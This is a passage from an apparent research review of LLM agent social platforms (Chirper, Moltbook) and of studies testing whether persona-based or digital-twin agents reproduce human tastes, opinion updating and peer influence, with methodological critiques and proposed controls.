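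The agent effect accounts for each agent's usual style, and the week effect accounts for shifts that all agents share. A positive γ means that agents move towards the accounts they follow. But an agent and the accounts it follows might still respond to the same events, or influence each other at the same time. Fadaei and colleagues therefore made a second estimate using agents two steps away. Suppose Ana follows Ben and Ben follows Cara, but Ana doesn't follow Cara. If Cara can affect Ana only through Ben, then the part of Ben's score that Cara's score predicts can serve as a cleaner measure of Ben's influence on Ana.

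By this method, γ was statistically significant only in weeks 33 to 40, when it was 0.07, and in weeks 41 to 48, when it was 0.25. A γ of 0.25 means that an agent's next weekly change was a quarter of a standard deviation higher when the average score of the accounts it followed was one standard deviation higher.

The simpler regression gave 0.02 and 0.05 for the same two periods. If shared events had inflated those estimates, the correction should have lowered them, but it made them several times larger. The weekly scores may be noisy, which would hide real influence in the simpler regression. Or the key assumption may fail, because Ana could easily see Cara's posts, since Chirper shows agents recent activity, and all three may share an interest that changes their language at the same time.

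Fadaei and colleagues conclude that agents first selected similar neighbours and later adjusted to them, as people often do. The evidence for early selection is fairly good, but the evidence for later influence depends on that assumption. The researchers also describe agents' gendered language as fluid, but an agent's score tended to return to its own usual level after an unusual week, so much of the movement may be ordinary variation around a stable style.

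### Do Moltbook agents adapt to one another?

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that agents hardly adapted in Moltbook's first weeks. To test first whether agents learn from votes, they divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks of, for example, ten. They then checked whether each block moved towards the best-rated 30% of posts in the previous block and away from the worst-rated 30%. The blocks did neither, and shuffling the votes gave nearly the same result.

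They then compared about twenty of an agent's posts from before and after it commented on someone else's post. The agent's later posts were no more similar to that post than its earlier ones. The result was much the same for randomly chosen posts from that day that the agent had not commented on.

These tests could easily miss a change of opinion. Li, Li and Zhou used ordinary embeddings to compare posts. These capture topic better than stance, so an agent that switched from supporting a policy to opposing it might show almost no change. An agent may also learn from posts it reads but never comments on, and Moltbook keeps no public record of what agents read. The results are therefore weaker evidence that agents don't persuade one another than that they don't take up one another's topics.

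*MoltNet* (2026), by contrast, reports that agents posted more after receiving upvotes, drifted from their personas and converged on the norms of their forums. The first finding is compatible with Li, Li and Zhou's, since an agent can post more without changing what it writes. The convergence on forum norms is harder to reconcile with their results, unless the forums changed because different agents were posting in them.

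*Attraction, Not Adaptation* argues that posts in some forums become more alike because new agents arrive already fitting in and agents who don't fit leave sooner. It covers 377,018 posts in 42 forums over 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 forums and less alike in 8, while the forums' vocabularies grew further apart. Agents active for at least ten weeks did not generally converge, even in the forums where posts became more alike.

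The paper's evidence that newcomers already fit in is that their first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to other posts in the same forum and 0.34 to posts in a random other forum. But each agent wrote its first post for the forum it had joined, perhaps after reading other posts there, and nearly any agent would write about security in a cybersecurity forum. It would be more convincing to compare posts in the new forum with what the agent had written elsewhere before joining.

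The evidence that less typical agents leave sooner is also weak. Agents whose posts were more typical of their forum stayed an average of 3.69 weeks, compared with 3.40 for the rest. Forums with more newcomers converged less, which is surprising if changing membership drives convergence. The strongest part of the argument is that long-standing agents did not change, which is consistent with Li, Li and Zhou's findings.

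Findings also seem to conflict on whether Moltbook has leaders. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) identifies a core of influential agents in a snapshot of the network. Li, Li and Zhou built a new network for each day and found that the most central agents kept changing. Both findings can be right, because a network can have a core every day with different agents in it. Neither analysis shows that central agents change what other agents think.

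Moltbook can look like a human community even when its agents have little influence on one another. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that attention on the platform is very unequal and fades over time, much as it does among people. Such platform-wide patterns are therefore weak evidence that the agents affect one another as people do.

### Can a recommender predict what agents will like?

Recommendation systems rely on users having lasting tastes. Collaborative filtering, a standard method, uses patterns in many users' past choices, for example that people who liked one film usually liked another. If agents have no stable preferences, collaborative filtering should do no better than recommending whatever is popular.

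Li, Han and Zhang tested nine methods on about 80,000 Moltbook agents. Each method used nine weeks of posts and comments to suggest forums that an agent had not yet visited, and the tenth week showed which ones it joined. Recall is the share of an agent's new forums that appeared among ten suggestions. The ranking score is 1 if the first suggestion is correct, 1/2 if the second is the first correct one, and so on. Both are averages over agents:

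| Method | Basis for its suggestions | Recall | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 0.00% | 0.000 |
| TopPopular | Total activity in each forum | 2.32% | 0.016 |
| ItemKNN | Forums that share members with the agent's forums | 2.36% | 0.023 |
| LightGCN | The network of agents and forums | 2.36% | 0.020 |
| SASRec | The order in which agents visited forums | 2.32% | 0.022 |
| BPR-MF | A learned taste profile for each agent | 1.53% | 0.009 |
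| UserKNN | Agents with similar histories | 1.52% | 0.015 |
| HybridMF | A learned profile plus the content of posts | 1.31% | 0.009 |
| ContentBased | Similarity to the agent's own posts | 0.56% | 0.004 |

No method found significantly more of the new forums than suggesting popular ones did. Suggestions based on learned taste profiles did worse, even for agents that had visited at least eleven forums. For those agents, BPR-MF had a recall of 0.31% and ItemKNN 1.20%, so a shortage of data on individual agents can't fully explain the failure.

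Li, Han and Zhang conclude that personal preferences are a weaker signal than the structure of the platform. But their personal and structural methods overlap somewhat, because ItemKNN also starts from the agent's own history. Its ranking score was nearly 50% higher than the popularity list's, so an agent's past choices may help predict which popular forum it will join next.

The bigger limitation is that the test excluded forums an agent had already visited. An agent that returned to the same two forums every week would have very stable preferences, but none of those return visits would count. The average agent had visited only about two forums in nine weeks, so returning may well have been normal. Li, Li and Zhou's finding that agents' posts changed little over time also suggests stable interests. The recommendation study shows that new interests are hard to predict, but it didn't test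 whether existing interests last.

Agents' public descriptions didn't help predict new forums either. Suggestions based on them alone had a recall of 0.11%. This is a weak test, because 37% of the agents had no description and the rest had a median length of 33 characters, about as long as "An AI lobster exploring the AI world".

The methods did not become less accurate when the gap between training and testing grew from one week to four, whereas human tastes usually drift enough to reduce accuracy. Agents' interests may be steadier than people's, or the methods may have mostly predicted popularity, and the same forums stayed popular. The study had no matched human group for comparison. Li, Han and Zhang note that LightGCN found a similar share of new items in a sparse set of human book ratings, so low scores alone don't distinguish agents from people.

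### Operators, models and memory

Human owners can produce changes that look like social learning. If an owner sees that one kind of post earns votes and edits the agent's SOUL.md to encourage it, the agent will seem to have learned from the votes, because researchers can't see the file. Similarly, an agent will seem to have chosen a forum that its owner told it to join. Moltbook can have the same effect, since *Form Without Function* reports that changes to the platform's instructions altered agents' behaviour overnight. Owner influence is less of a problem on Chirper because users give up control of an agent once they have created it.

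The Moltbook archive also doesn't record which model each agent runs on. Two agents with the same model may write alike without having interacted, and an update to a popular model could change thousands of agents at once. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* addresses this by subtracting the platform-wide average from each week's posts. After this subtraction, posts still became more alike in 32 of the 42 forums. The subtraction would remove a change that affected every forum equally, but not the effect of an update to one model whose agents are concentrated in particular forums.

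Memory matters most for interpreting the lack of adaptation, but the studies disagree about which agents have it. Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook agents as having memory and Chirper agents as lacking it, although both Chirper studies describe a memory system. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* assumes that Moltbook agents have no autobiographical memory, while Li, Han and Zhang say that it is optional and limited. An agent that forgets its votes between sessions can't learn from them, even if its model readily follows peers within one prompt. The weak influence on Moltbook therefore doesn't contradict the strong conformity in laboratory experiments.

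Some agents can also make lasting changes to themselves. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) notes that agents with permission to edit their own SOUL.md may do so, and that such edits have led to documented cases of personality drift. If researchers knew which agents had this permission or a working memory, they could test whether those agents adapt to their neighbours more than others do.

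A platform could settle much of the question by randomising what agents see. It could randomly split a forum's agents into two groups, show one group posts from one side of a debate and the other posts on an unrelated subject, then compare what the two groups write a week later. The agents would keep their usual owners, models and memories.

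## Whether social interaction makes simulated agents more human-like

Some researchers hope that simulated people will become more lifelike after talking to one another. This is plausible because people form their opinions and tastes partly through contact with others, and an agent that has only a persona has no such history. But if agents are realistic after a discussion, that doesn't show that the discussion helped, since they may have been just as realistic before it.

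A good test compares the agents with matched people, who have the same characteristics as the personas and answer the same questions. Researchers would measure how far the agents are from these people before any interaction and again afterwards. They would also measure copies of the same agents that went through just as many rounds without peers. The benefit of interaction is then

gain = D(agents without peers, people) − D(agents with peers, people)

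Here D is a distance between two groups' final opinions, such as the difference between their averages. Suppose 60% of people support a policy after discussing it. Support among the agents starts at 75% and falls to 65% if they talk, or to 63% if they write alone for the same number of rounds. Talking reduces their error from 15 points to 5, but writing alone reduces it to 3, so the gain from social interaction is −2 points.

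The answer also depends on what the researcher wants to reproduce. Agents could match people's starting opinions or tastes, how a person's opinion changes after reading one message, how it changes over a whole discussion, or the distribution of opinions in a group. An agent that responds to messages exactly as a person does will still end up with a different opinion from that person if it starts with a different one.

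For preferences, no published study seems to have run this whole test on agents that exchange recommendations and take on traits from their neighbours, though some cover parts of it. The LLM Music Lab of Hashemi and colleagues compared agents' choices with people's, but its agents acted only once and had fixed personas. In the GGBond and AFSPP simulations, agents' interests or personalities can change. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes the first and *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) the second, but neither description mentions a comparison with people.

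### The tastes agents start with

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, tested whether personas alone give agents realistic tastes in music. They took 9,249 respondents to a 2012 US survey on the arts and wrote a persona for each from the person's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and urban or rural home. Three models then answered as these people, saying which of 17 genres they liked. Each persona answered 60 times across the three models. These are the percentages who liked some of the genres:

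| Genre | People | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk | 19 | 82 | 61 | 45 |
| Gospel | 26 | 86 | 89 | 76 |
| Blues | 31 | 74 | 92 | 58 |
| Classic rock | 51 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| Hip-hop | 19 | 18 | 19 | 24 |
| Reggae | 16 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| Average of all 17 | 24 | 46 | 46 | 40 |

The simulated people liked far more music than real people did, although the models came close on hip-hop. They also got wrong which tastes go together. Ma and colleagues measured this with Cramér's V, which is 0 when liking one genre is unrelated to liking another and 1 when one fully predicts the other. Averaged over all 136 pairs of genres, V was 0.26 for real people and 0.25 for simulated people, but the values for individual pairs were barely correlated between the two groups (r = 0.06). For blues and classic rock, V was 0.40 among real people and 0.04 among simulated people,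 while for hip-hop and bluegrass it was 0.07 among real people and 0.61 among simulated people.

Cramér's V does not show the direction of a link, so 0.61 could mean that nearly all simulated hip-hop fans dislike bluegrass. Some links are missing because the simulated agents like too many genres. If 96% of a population likes classic rock and 74% likes blues, as with GPT-4.1, the two tastes can't have a positive link stronger than about 0.34, because too few people dislike classic rock.

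The models also exaggerated some social differences. In the real survey, women were about 11 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar men to like Broadway musicals. The gap among the simulated people was about 56 points.

Language models have preferences even without a persona. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) had eight models choose between pairs of films. The models preferred films that critics admire but few people have seen to box-office hits that critics ignore. GPT-5.4 chose the critics' film in 88% of such pairs and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano in 70%. The study didn't give people the same choices, so it doesn't show how far the models' tastes are from human ones. Ordinary users of the film site IMDb also rated the critics' films higher, and accounting for these ratings removed much of the hits' disadvantage. The models' rankings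 changed when the prompt asked for a recommendation for a general audience, so what an agent recommends to its neighbours may differ from its own stated preference.

Talking to one another could easily make the simulated respondents' music tastes less realistic. Agents that mostly tell their friends what they like give one another reasons to like more genres but few reasons to give any up. To match the survey, most of the simulated gospel fans would have to lose interest in gospel. An easy way to test this would be to let Ma and colleagues' simulated respondents exchange recommendations and compare them with a control group whose members reconsider their tastes alone.

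### Starting opinions and the influence of peers

To study opinions, researchers have built agents that each imitate one real person, often called digital twins. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) made twins of 341 people from an earlier experiment on immigration and on oil and fuel. Each person had rated their belief in a statement from 0 to 4, seen what some others believed, rated it again and chosen whom to follow. Three rounds per person gave 1,023 samples. The researchers ran twelve models through the same steps, using each person's demographic details and personality scores.

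The twins' starting opinions already differed from people's. The models' ratings would have to move by an average of between 0.28 and 1.40 points to match the distribution of human ratings. The same measure gave 0.06 points for two random halves of the human sample. Reasoning models gave an average rating of 1.5, while people averaged about 2.3. Two thirds of the statements were false, so these models may have answered from their own knowledge instead of playing someone who believed the statement.

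To measure peer influence, Proma and colleagues correlated the change in each participant's rating with the gap between the peers' average and the participant's first rating. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and averaged 0.47 for the six non-reasoning models. It averaged 0.37 for the six reasoning models, or 0.45 without Qwen3 4B, which scored −0.02. The other eleven models all scored higher than people, and the difference was statistically significant for all but Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-120b.

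Proma and colleagues conclude that the models are more conformist than people. This is supported by the fact that the twins changed their ratings more on average. The correlation is weaker evidence, because it measures how reliably agents move towards their peers, not how far. For example, an agent that always closes just a tenth of the gap has a correlation of 1.

The correlation can also be high when peers have no influence, because the first rating is part of both the gap and the change. Suppose an agent ignores its peers and draws two independent ratings from the same distribution as theirs. If its first rating happens to be high, its peers' ratings and its own second rating will probably be lower. With three peers, the correlation would be about 0.61, higher than for any of the twelve models. People's ratings also vary by chance, so the problem affects the results for both people and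 models, but perhaps not equally. Asking some of the twins for a second rating without showing them any peers would measure the effect and provide the control that the before-and-after test requires.

The models were better at predicting whom people would follow. The average opinion of the accounts a twin chose correlated strongly with that of the accounts its human counterpart chose. But most models chose accounts further from their own starting opinion than people did, which Proma and colleagues take as a sign of weaker homophily. The gap may partly reflect errors in the twins' starting opinions, because a twin that starts with the wrong opinion will often be further from the accounts it follows even if it picks exactly the ones its human picked.

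### A single change of opinion

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta et al., 2026) separated changes in opinion from starting opinions. The study asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Participants rated their opinion on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and rated it again. Six models then simulated each participant's second answer, given the same comments, the participant's real first answer and familiarity with the topic, and a persona with demographic details and personality scores.

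When given participants' real first answers, the models had little average bias, with predictions that differed from people's final opinions by −0.06 to 0.12 points. Only the difference for Llama 3.3 70B was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Errors for individual participants were much larger, from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average bias, 0.01, because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but its individual error was 0.82. It would help to compare these errors with those of a rule that predicts no change, since many participants kept their first answer.

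The models also changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. They chose the neutral answer too often and, in most cases, the extreme answers too rarely.

The models also could not predict which comments a participant would find convincing, as the correlation between their rankings and people's was close to zero. This may be partly unavoidable, because people disagreed a lot about which comments were best, so there was little common ranking to learn. The models, however, tended to prefer the same comments whichever persona they were playing, so a population of such agents would respond too uniformly to a good argument.

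Averages hid another difference between Gemini agents and people. Gemini agents' support for a basic income fell by 0.54 points after the comments when the statement they read said everyone should receive one, but by only 0.05 when it said the opposite. People's support fell by 0.43 and 0.36, respectively. The average falls across the two wordings, 0.30 for Gemini and 0.40 for people, look fairly similar.

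Pohl and colleagues then made the models guess the first answers from the persona and the participant's familiarity with the topic. All six produced unrealistic distributions of first answers and, after reading the comments, of final answers. This shows that personas are a poor substitute for real opinions. It is weaker evidence about how the models update, because a wrong final opinion may carry over the error in the first one. Comparing the error before and after the comments would show whether reading them helped.

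Pohl and colleagues warn that a simulation could drift away from human opinions over many rounds, even if it starts with real ones, because each round begins with the opinions the model produced in the last. They tested only one round, so this drift is a prediction from their results, not an observation.

### Pairs that compromise

A longer sequence of decisions can show how two agents adjust to each other. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which players choose one of nine locations. Locations further along offer larger rewards but a greater risk of attack by a predator. Players make 120 choices alone and then 60 in pairs, where the midpoint of their two choices decides the outcome for both. The researchers compared 764 people with 800 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B.

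Without personas, the agents' appetite for risk varied only about half as much as people's. Okada and colleagues therefore gave the agents cautious, neutral or risk-seeking personas. Partners moved towards each other in both populations, but by different amounts, measured here in locations:

| | Cautious partner | Bolder partner |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Agents | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Human partners moved closer to each other by about 0.9 locations in total, and agent partners by about 1.0. The bolder partner moved more in human pairs, but the cautious partner moved more in agent pairs, so measuring only the total would make the agents seem more realistic than they are.

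People also adjusted more than agents from one choice to the next. A person who had been one location ahead of their partner moved back by an average of 0.37 on the next choice, while an agent moved back by 0.08. When their partner had just moved one location forward, people moved back by 0.15. The agents' response was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Okada and colleagues conclude that agents compromise without the reciprocity people show.

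The human figures may overstate reciprocity, however, because a return to normal after an unusually bold choice looks like a concession to the partner. If two players ignored each other and their choices varied randomly around fixed preferences, the study's regression would give values of about 0.67 and 0.33, larger than people's 0.37 and 0.15. Some of the gap between people and agents may therefore exist only because people's choices vary more. Pairing each person's choices with those of someone else's partner would show how much of the reciprocity is real. The study also used only one model, and its personas may have made the agents unusually consistent.

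### Groups of four and a public debate on nuclear power

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu et al., 2025) recorded how 2,788 people in the US changed their opinions in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Participants privately rated their opinion from 1 to 6, then chatted with each of the other three in turn, writing a short public post before each chat. Afterwards, they rated their opinion again. Because each pair in a group chatted exactly once, the researchers knew everything each person had read.

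They built a twin of each participant from the person's demographic details, first opinion and reasons, and first post. The twins then carried on the discussion themselves. The table shows the change in the standard deviation of opinions within a group. A more negative number means the group's opinions moved closer together. The last column is for the same Llama model after further training on what people in other groups had written.

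| | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Private opinions | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.06 |

Groups of Llama agents converged more than human groups did, especially in their private opinions. The difference in public posts is less certain because it is small compared with the reported margins of error. Both people and agents tended to move towards their first partner's opinion, but the agents reacted more strongly, which probably explains some of the extra convergence. In one group, a participant said at the start that billionaires own the mainstream news and that it can't be trusted, and still thought so at the end. The untrained agent simulating that participant said it had changed its mind and ended up at the opposite end of the scale.

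Classical rules do not necessarily do better. A DeGroot rule fitted to the data brought public opinions even closer together than Llama did, with a change of −0.37. Chuang and colleagues report that this rule predicted the convergence of individual groups well, but this is hard to reconcile with such a large average error.

The study found some evidence of drift, since errors were larger when the twins read their own simulated discussion than when they read the real one up to that point. But the real discussion also included the participant's own later posts, which make the final opinion easier to guess. A fairer comparison would give the twins only the partners' real messages.

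None of these comparisons separates the effect of interaction from that of extra rounds. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) comes closest. It is based on a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens who considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from the panel's first survey. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six. In a control called sealed monologue, the same agents went through the rounds without interacting with each other.

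The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions later changed. Debate did not consistently bring them closer to the panel than sealed monologue did. These results are the most direct evidence on the question, and they give little support to the idea that interaction makes agents more human-like.

This is still only one event, and the measure could miss some effects of deliberation. The researchers calculated the share who wanted to resume construction only among those who took a side. If debate leads undecided people to take sides in the same proportions as everyone else, this share will not change, even though many people have made up their minds. Counting undecided agents separately would show whether debate affects them as it affected the panel.

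### Agents in an Italian election

On a simulated platform, agents can also choose whom to talk to. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues based 100 agents on Twitter users who discussed the 2022 Italian election. They gave the agents realistic levels of activity and hostility, and divided them among four political coalitions in the same proportions as the real users. The agents posted, replied, followed one another and updated their opinions for 21 simulated days. The researchers varied the model, the starting network and which posts agents saw, and ran each combination ten times.

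The agents were best at reproducing how often people reply to supporters of their own coalition. With the smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, the median correlation with the real figures was 0.85 when agents mainly saw popular posts from accounts they followed, and 0.60 when they saw random posts. For replies between coalitions, the medians were 0.17 to 0.40.

About 91% of the correlations for replies within a coalition were not statistically significant. Each correlation uses only four data points, one per coalition, so it would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With so few points, neither the lack of significance nor a high median correlation is strong evidence for or against the simulation.

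The sizes of the coalitions may also explain some of the match. If everyone replied at random, a coalition with 40% of the users would send about 40% of its replies to its own members, and one with 10% would send about 10%. The researchers copied the coalitions' sizes from the real data, so even agents that ignored politics could produce a high correlation. Shuffling the recipients of the replies would show how much correlation the sizes produce on their own.

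The simulation did worse on hostile language, where 97–98% of the correlations were not significant. The agents' opinions generally drifted towards neutral. Composta and colleagues compared these changes with a Friedkin–Johnsen simulation and found that the two were often similar, though the LLM agents' opinions tended to change more abruptly. This suggests that the agents' opinions move somewhat as the Friedkin–Johnsen rule predicts. It doesn't show that Italian voters' opinions moved that way, because the study didn't compare the changes with real users' opinions over time.

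### How unrealistic individuals can produce a realistic group

Many different patterns of individual change lead to the same group result. Suppose that in each round a share a of supporters turn against a policy and a share b of opponents come to support it. Support stops changing when the two flows are equal, at

support = b / (a + b)

If 2% of supporters (a) and 3% of opponents (b) switch sides in each round, support settles at 60%. It settles at the same level if the rates are 20% and 30%, although 24% of the population then switch in each round instead of 2.4%. A simulation whose agents switch sides ten times as often as people do could therefore pass any test that measures only the level of support.

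The difference matters when someone uses the simulation to predict an intervention's effect. Suppose that after reading a post, ten of 100 people move two points towards agreement, while twenty of 100 agents move one point. The average rises by 0.2 points in both groups. If a warning label on the post prevented one-point changes but not two-point ones, it would cancel the post's whole effect on the agents without changing its effect on the people. This example exaggerates the pattern Pohl and colleagues found, in which agents changed more often than people but by smaller amounts.

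Interaction can bring a group's results closer to human results by accident. In Proma and colleagues' study, the reasoning models' starting opinions had an average standard deviation of 1.50, compared with 1.25 for people. If discussion drew those agents' opinions together and reduced the standard deviation by a sixth, it would match the human figure. Their average opinion could still be wrong by 0.8 points, and the agents would not have learned anything about how people think. The same convergence would worsen the match for a group that starts out too neutral. An improvement in one summary number after interaction is therefore convincing only if the changes in individual agents' opinions also become more realistic.

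### What improves the match with people

Giving agents real people's starting opinions was the most effective remedy in these studies. It removed most of the average bias in Pohl and colleagues' experiment, whereas demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference in the three models tested without them. These details also did little to predict how the human participants changed their minds. Researchers who want to simulate a debate would therefore probably do better to ask a few hundred people for their opinion on the topic than to write more elaborate demographic personas. However, real starting opinions only guarantee a realistic first round. Many people also end with the opinion they started with, so supplying it gives the model much of what it is supposed to predict.

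Interviews may help because they reveal much more about a person than age or income does. Proma and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built agents from interviews with about 1,000 people. The agents reproduced these people's answers almost as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. However, the study tested how people answer questions, not how they respond to one another. Putting interview-based agents through the discussions in DEBATE would show whether they remain accurate when they interact with peers.

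Training on human behaviour has also made agents more human-like. The trained Llama in DEBATE came closer to people on new groups and new topics, and Chuang and colleagues found similar improvements with Qwen and Mistral models. However, private opinions in the trained Llama's groups converged slightly less than people's did, and its predictions of how individuals would change were still imperfect.

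Other training results are harder to interpret because language models judged the agents. *AlignUSER* (2026) trains agents to behave consistently with the personas of recommendation system users. GPT-4o rated these agents 4.53 for human-likeness on film recommendations, compared with 4.41 for the best earlier system. The agents also predicted users' ratings of items more accurately than other methods did, which is better evidence because it does not depend on GPT-4o's ratings.

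In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) collected 57,239 comparisons in which eight software engineers picked the better of two possible steps, such as plans, remarks or actions, for an agent at a social event. Models trained on these choices behaved better at ten new events, as rated by GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. But the engineers chose steps for competence, such as whether a step was feasible and helped the agent reach its goal. More competent agents are not necessarily more human-like, since real guests sometimes arrive late or forget what they came to say.

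The best argument for interaction itself is that it can produce patterns that agents cannot show alone. An isolated agent has no friends, so only a social simulation can reproduce network structure. In *Learning to Make Friends* (Schneider, 2025), agents interacted repeatedly, rated one another and adjusted their behaviour with the help of a coaching signal. They formed stable ties and networks with properties of real online communities. The coaching signal rewarded motives that researchers have observed in real users, such as seeking information and emotional support, so some of the realism probably came from the rewards. The simulations by Gu and colleagues also matched the community structure of real networks more closely than a numerical rule did, but they got most individual changes of opinion wrong.

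Researchers could use the recordings in DEBATE to run most of the missing test for opinions. They could run each participant's twin twice for the same number of turns, once with partners and once writing alone, and compare both final opinions with the participant's own. If the twins with partners came closer to the individual participants, and not only to the group average, that would be good evidence that social interaction makes simulated people more lifelike.
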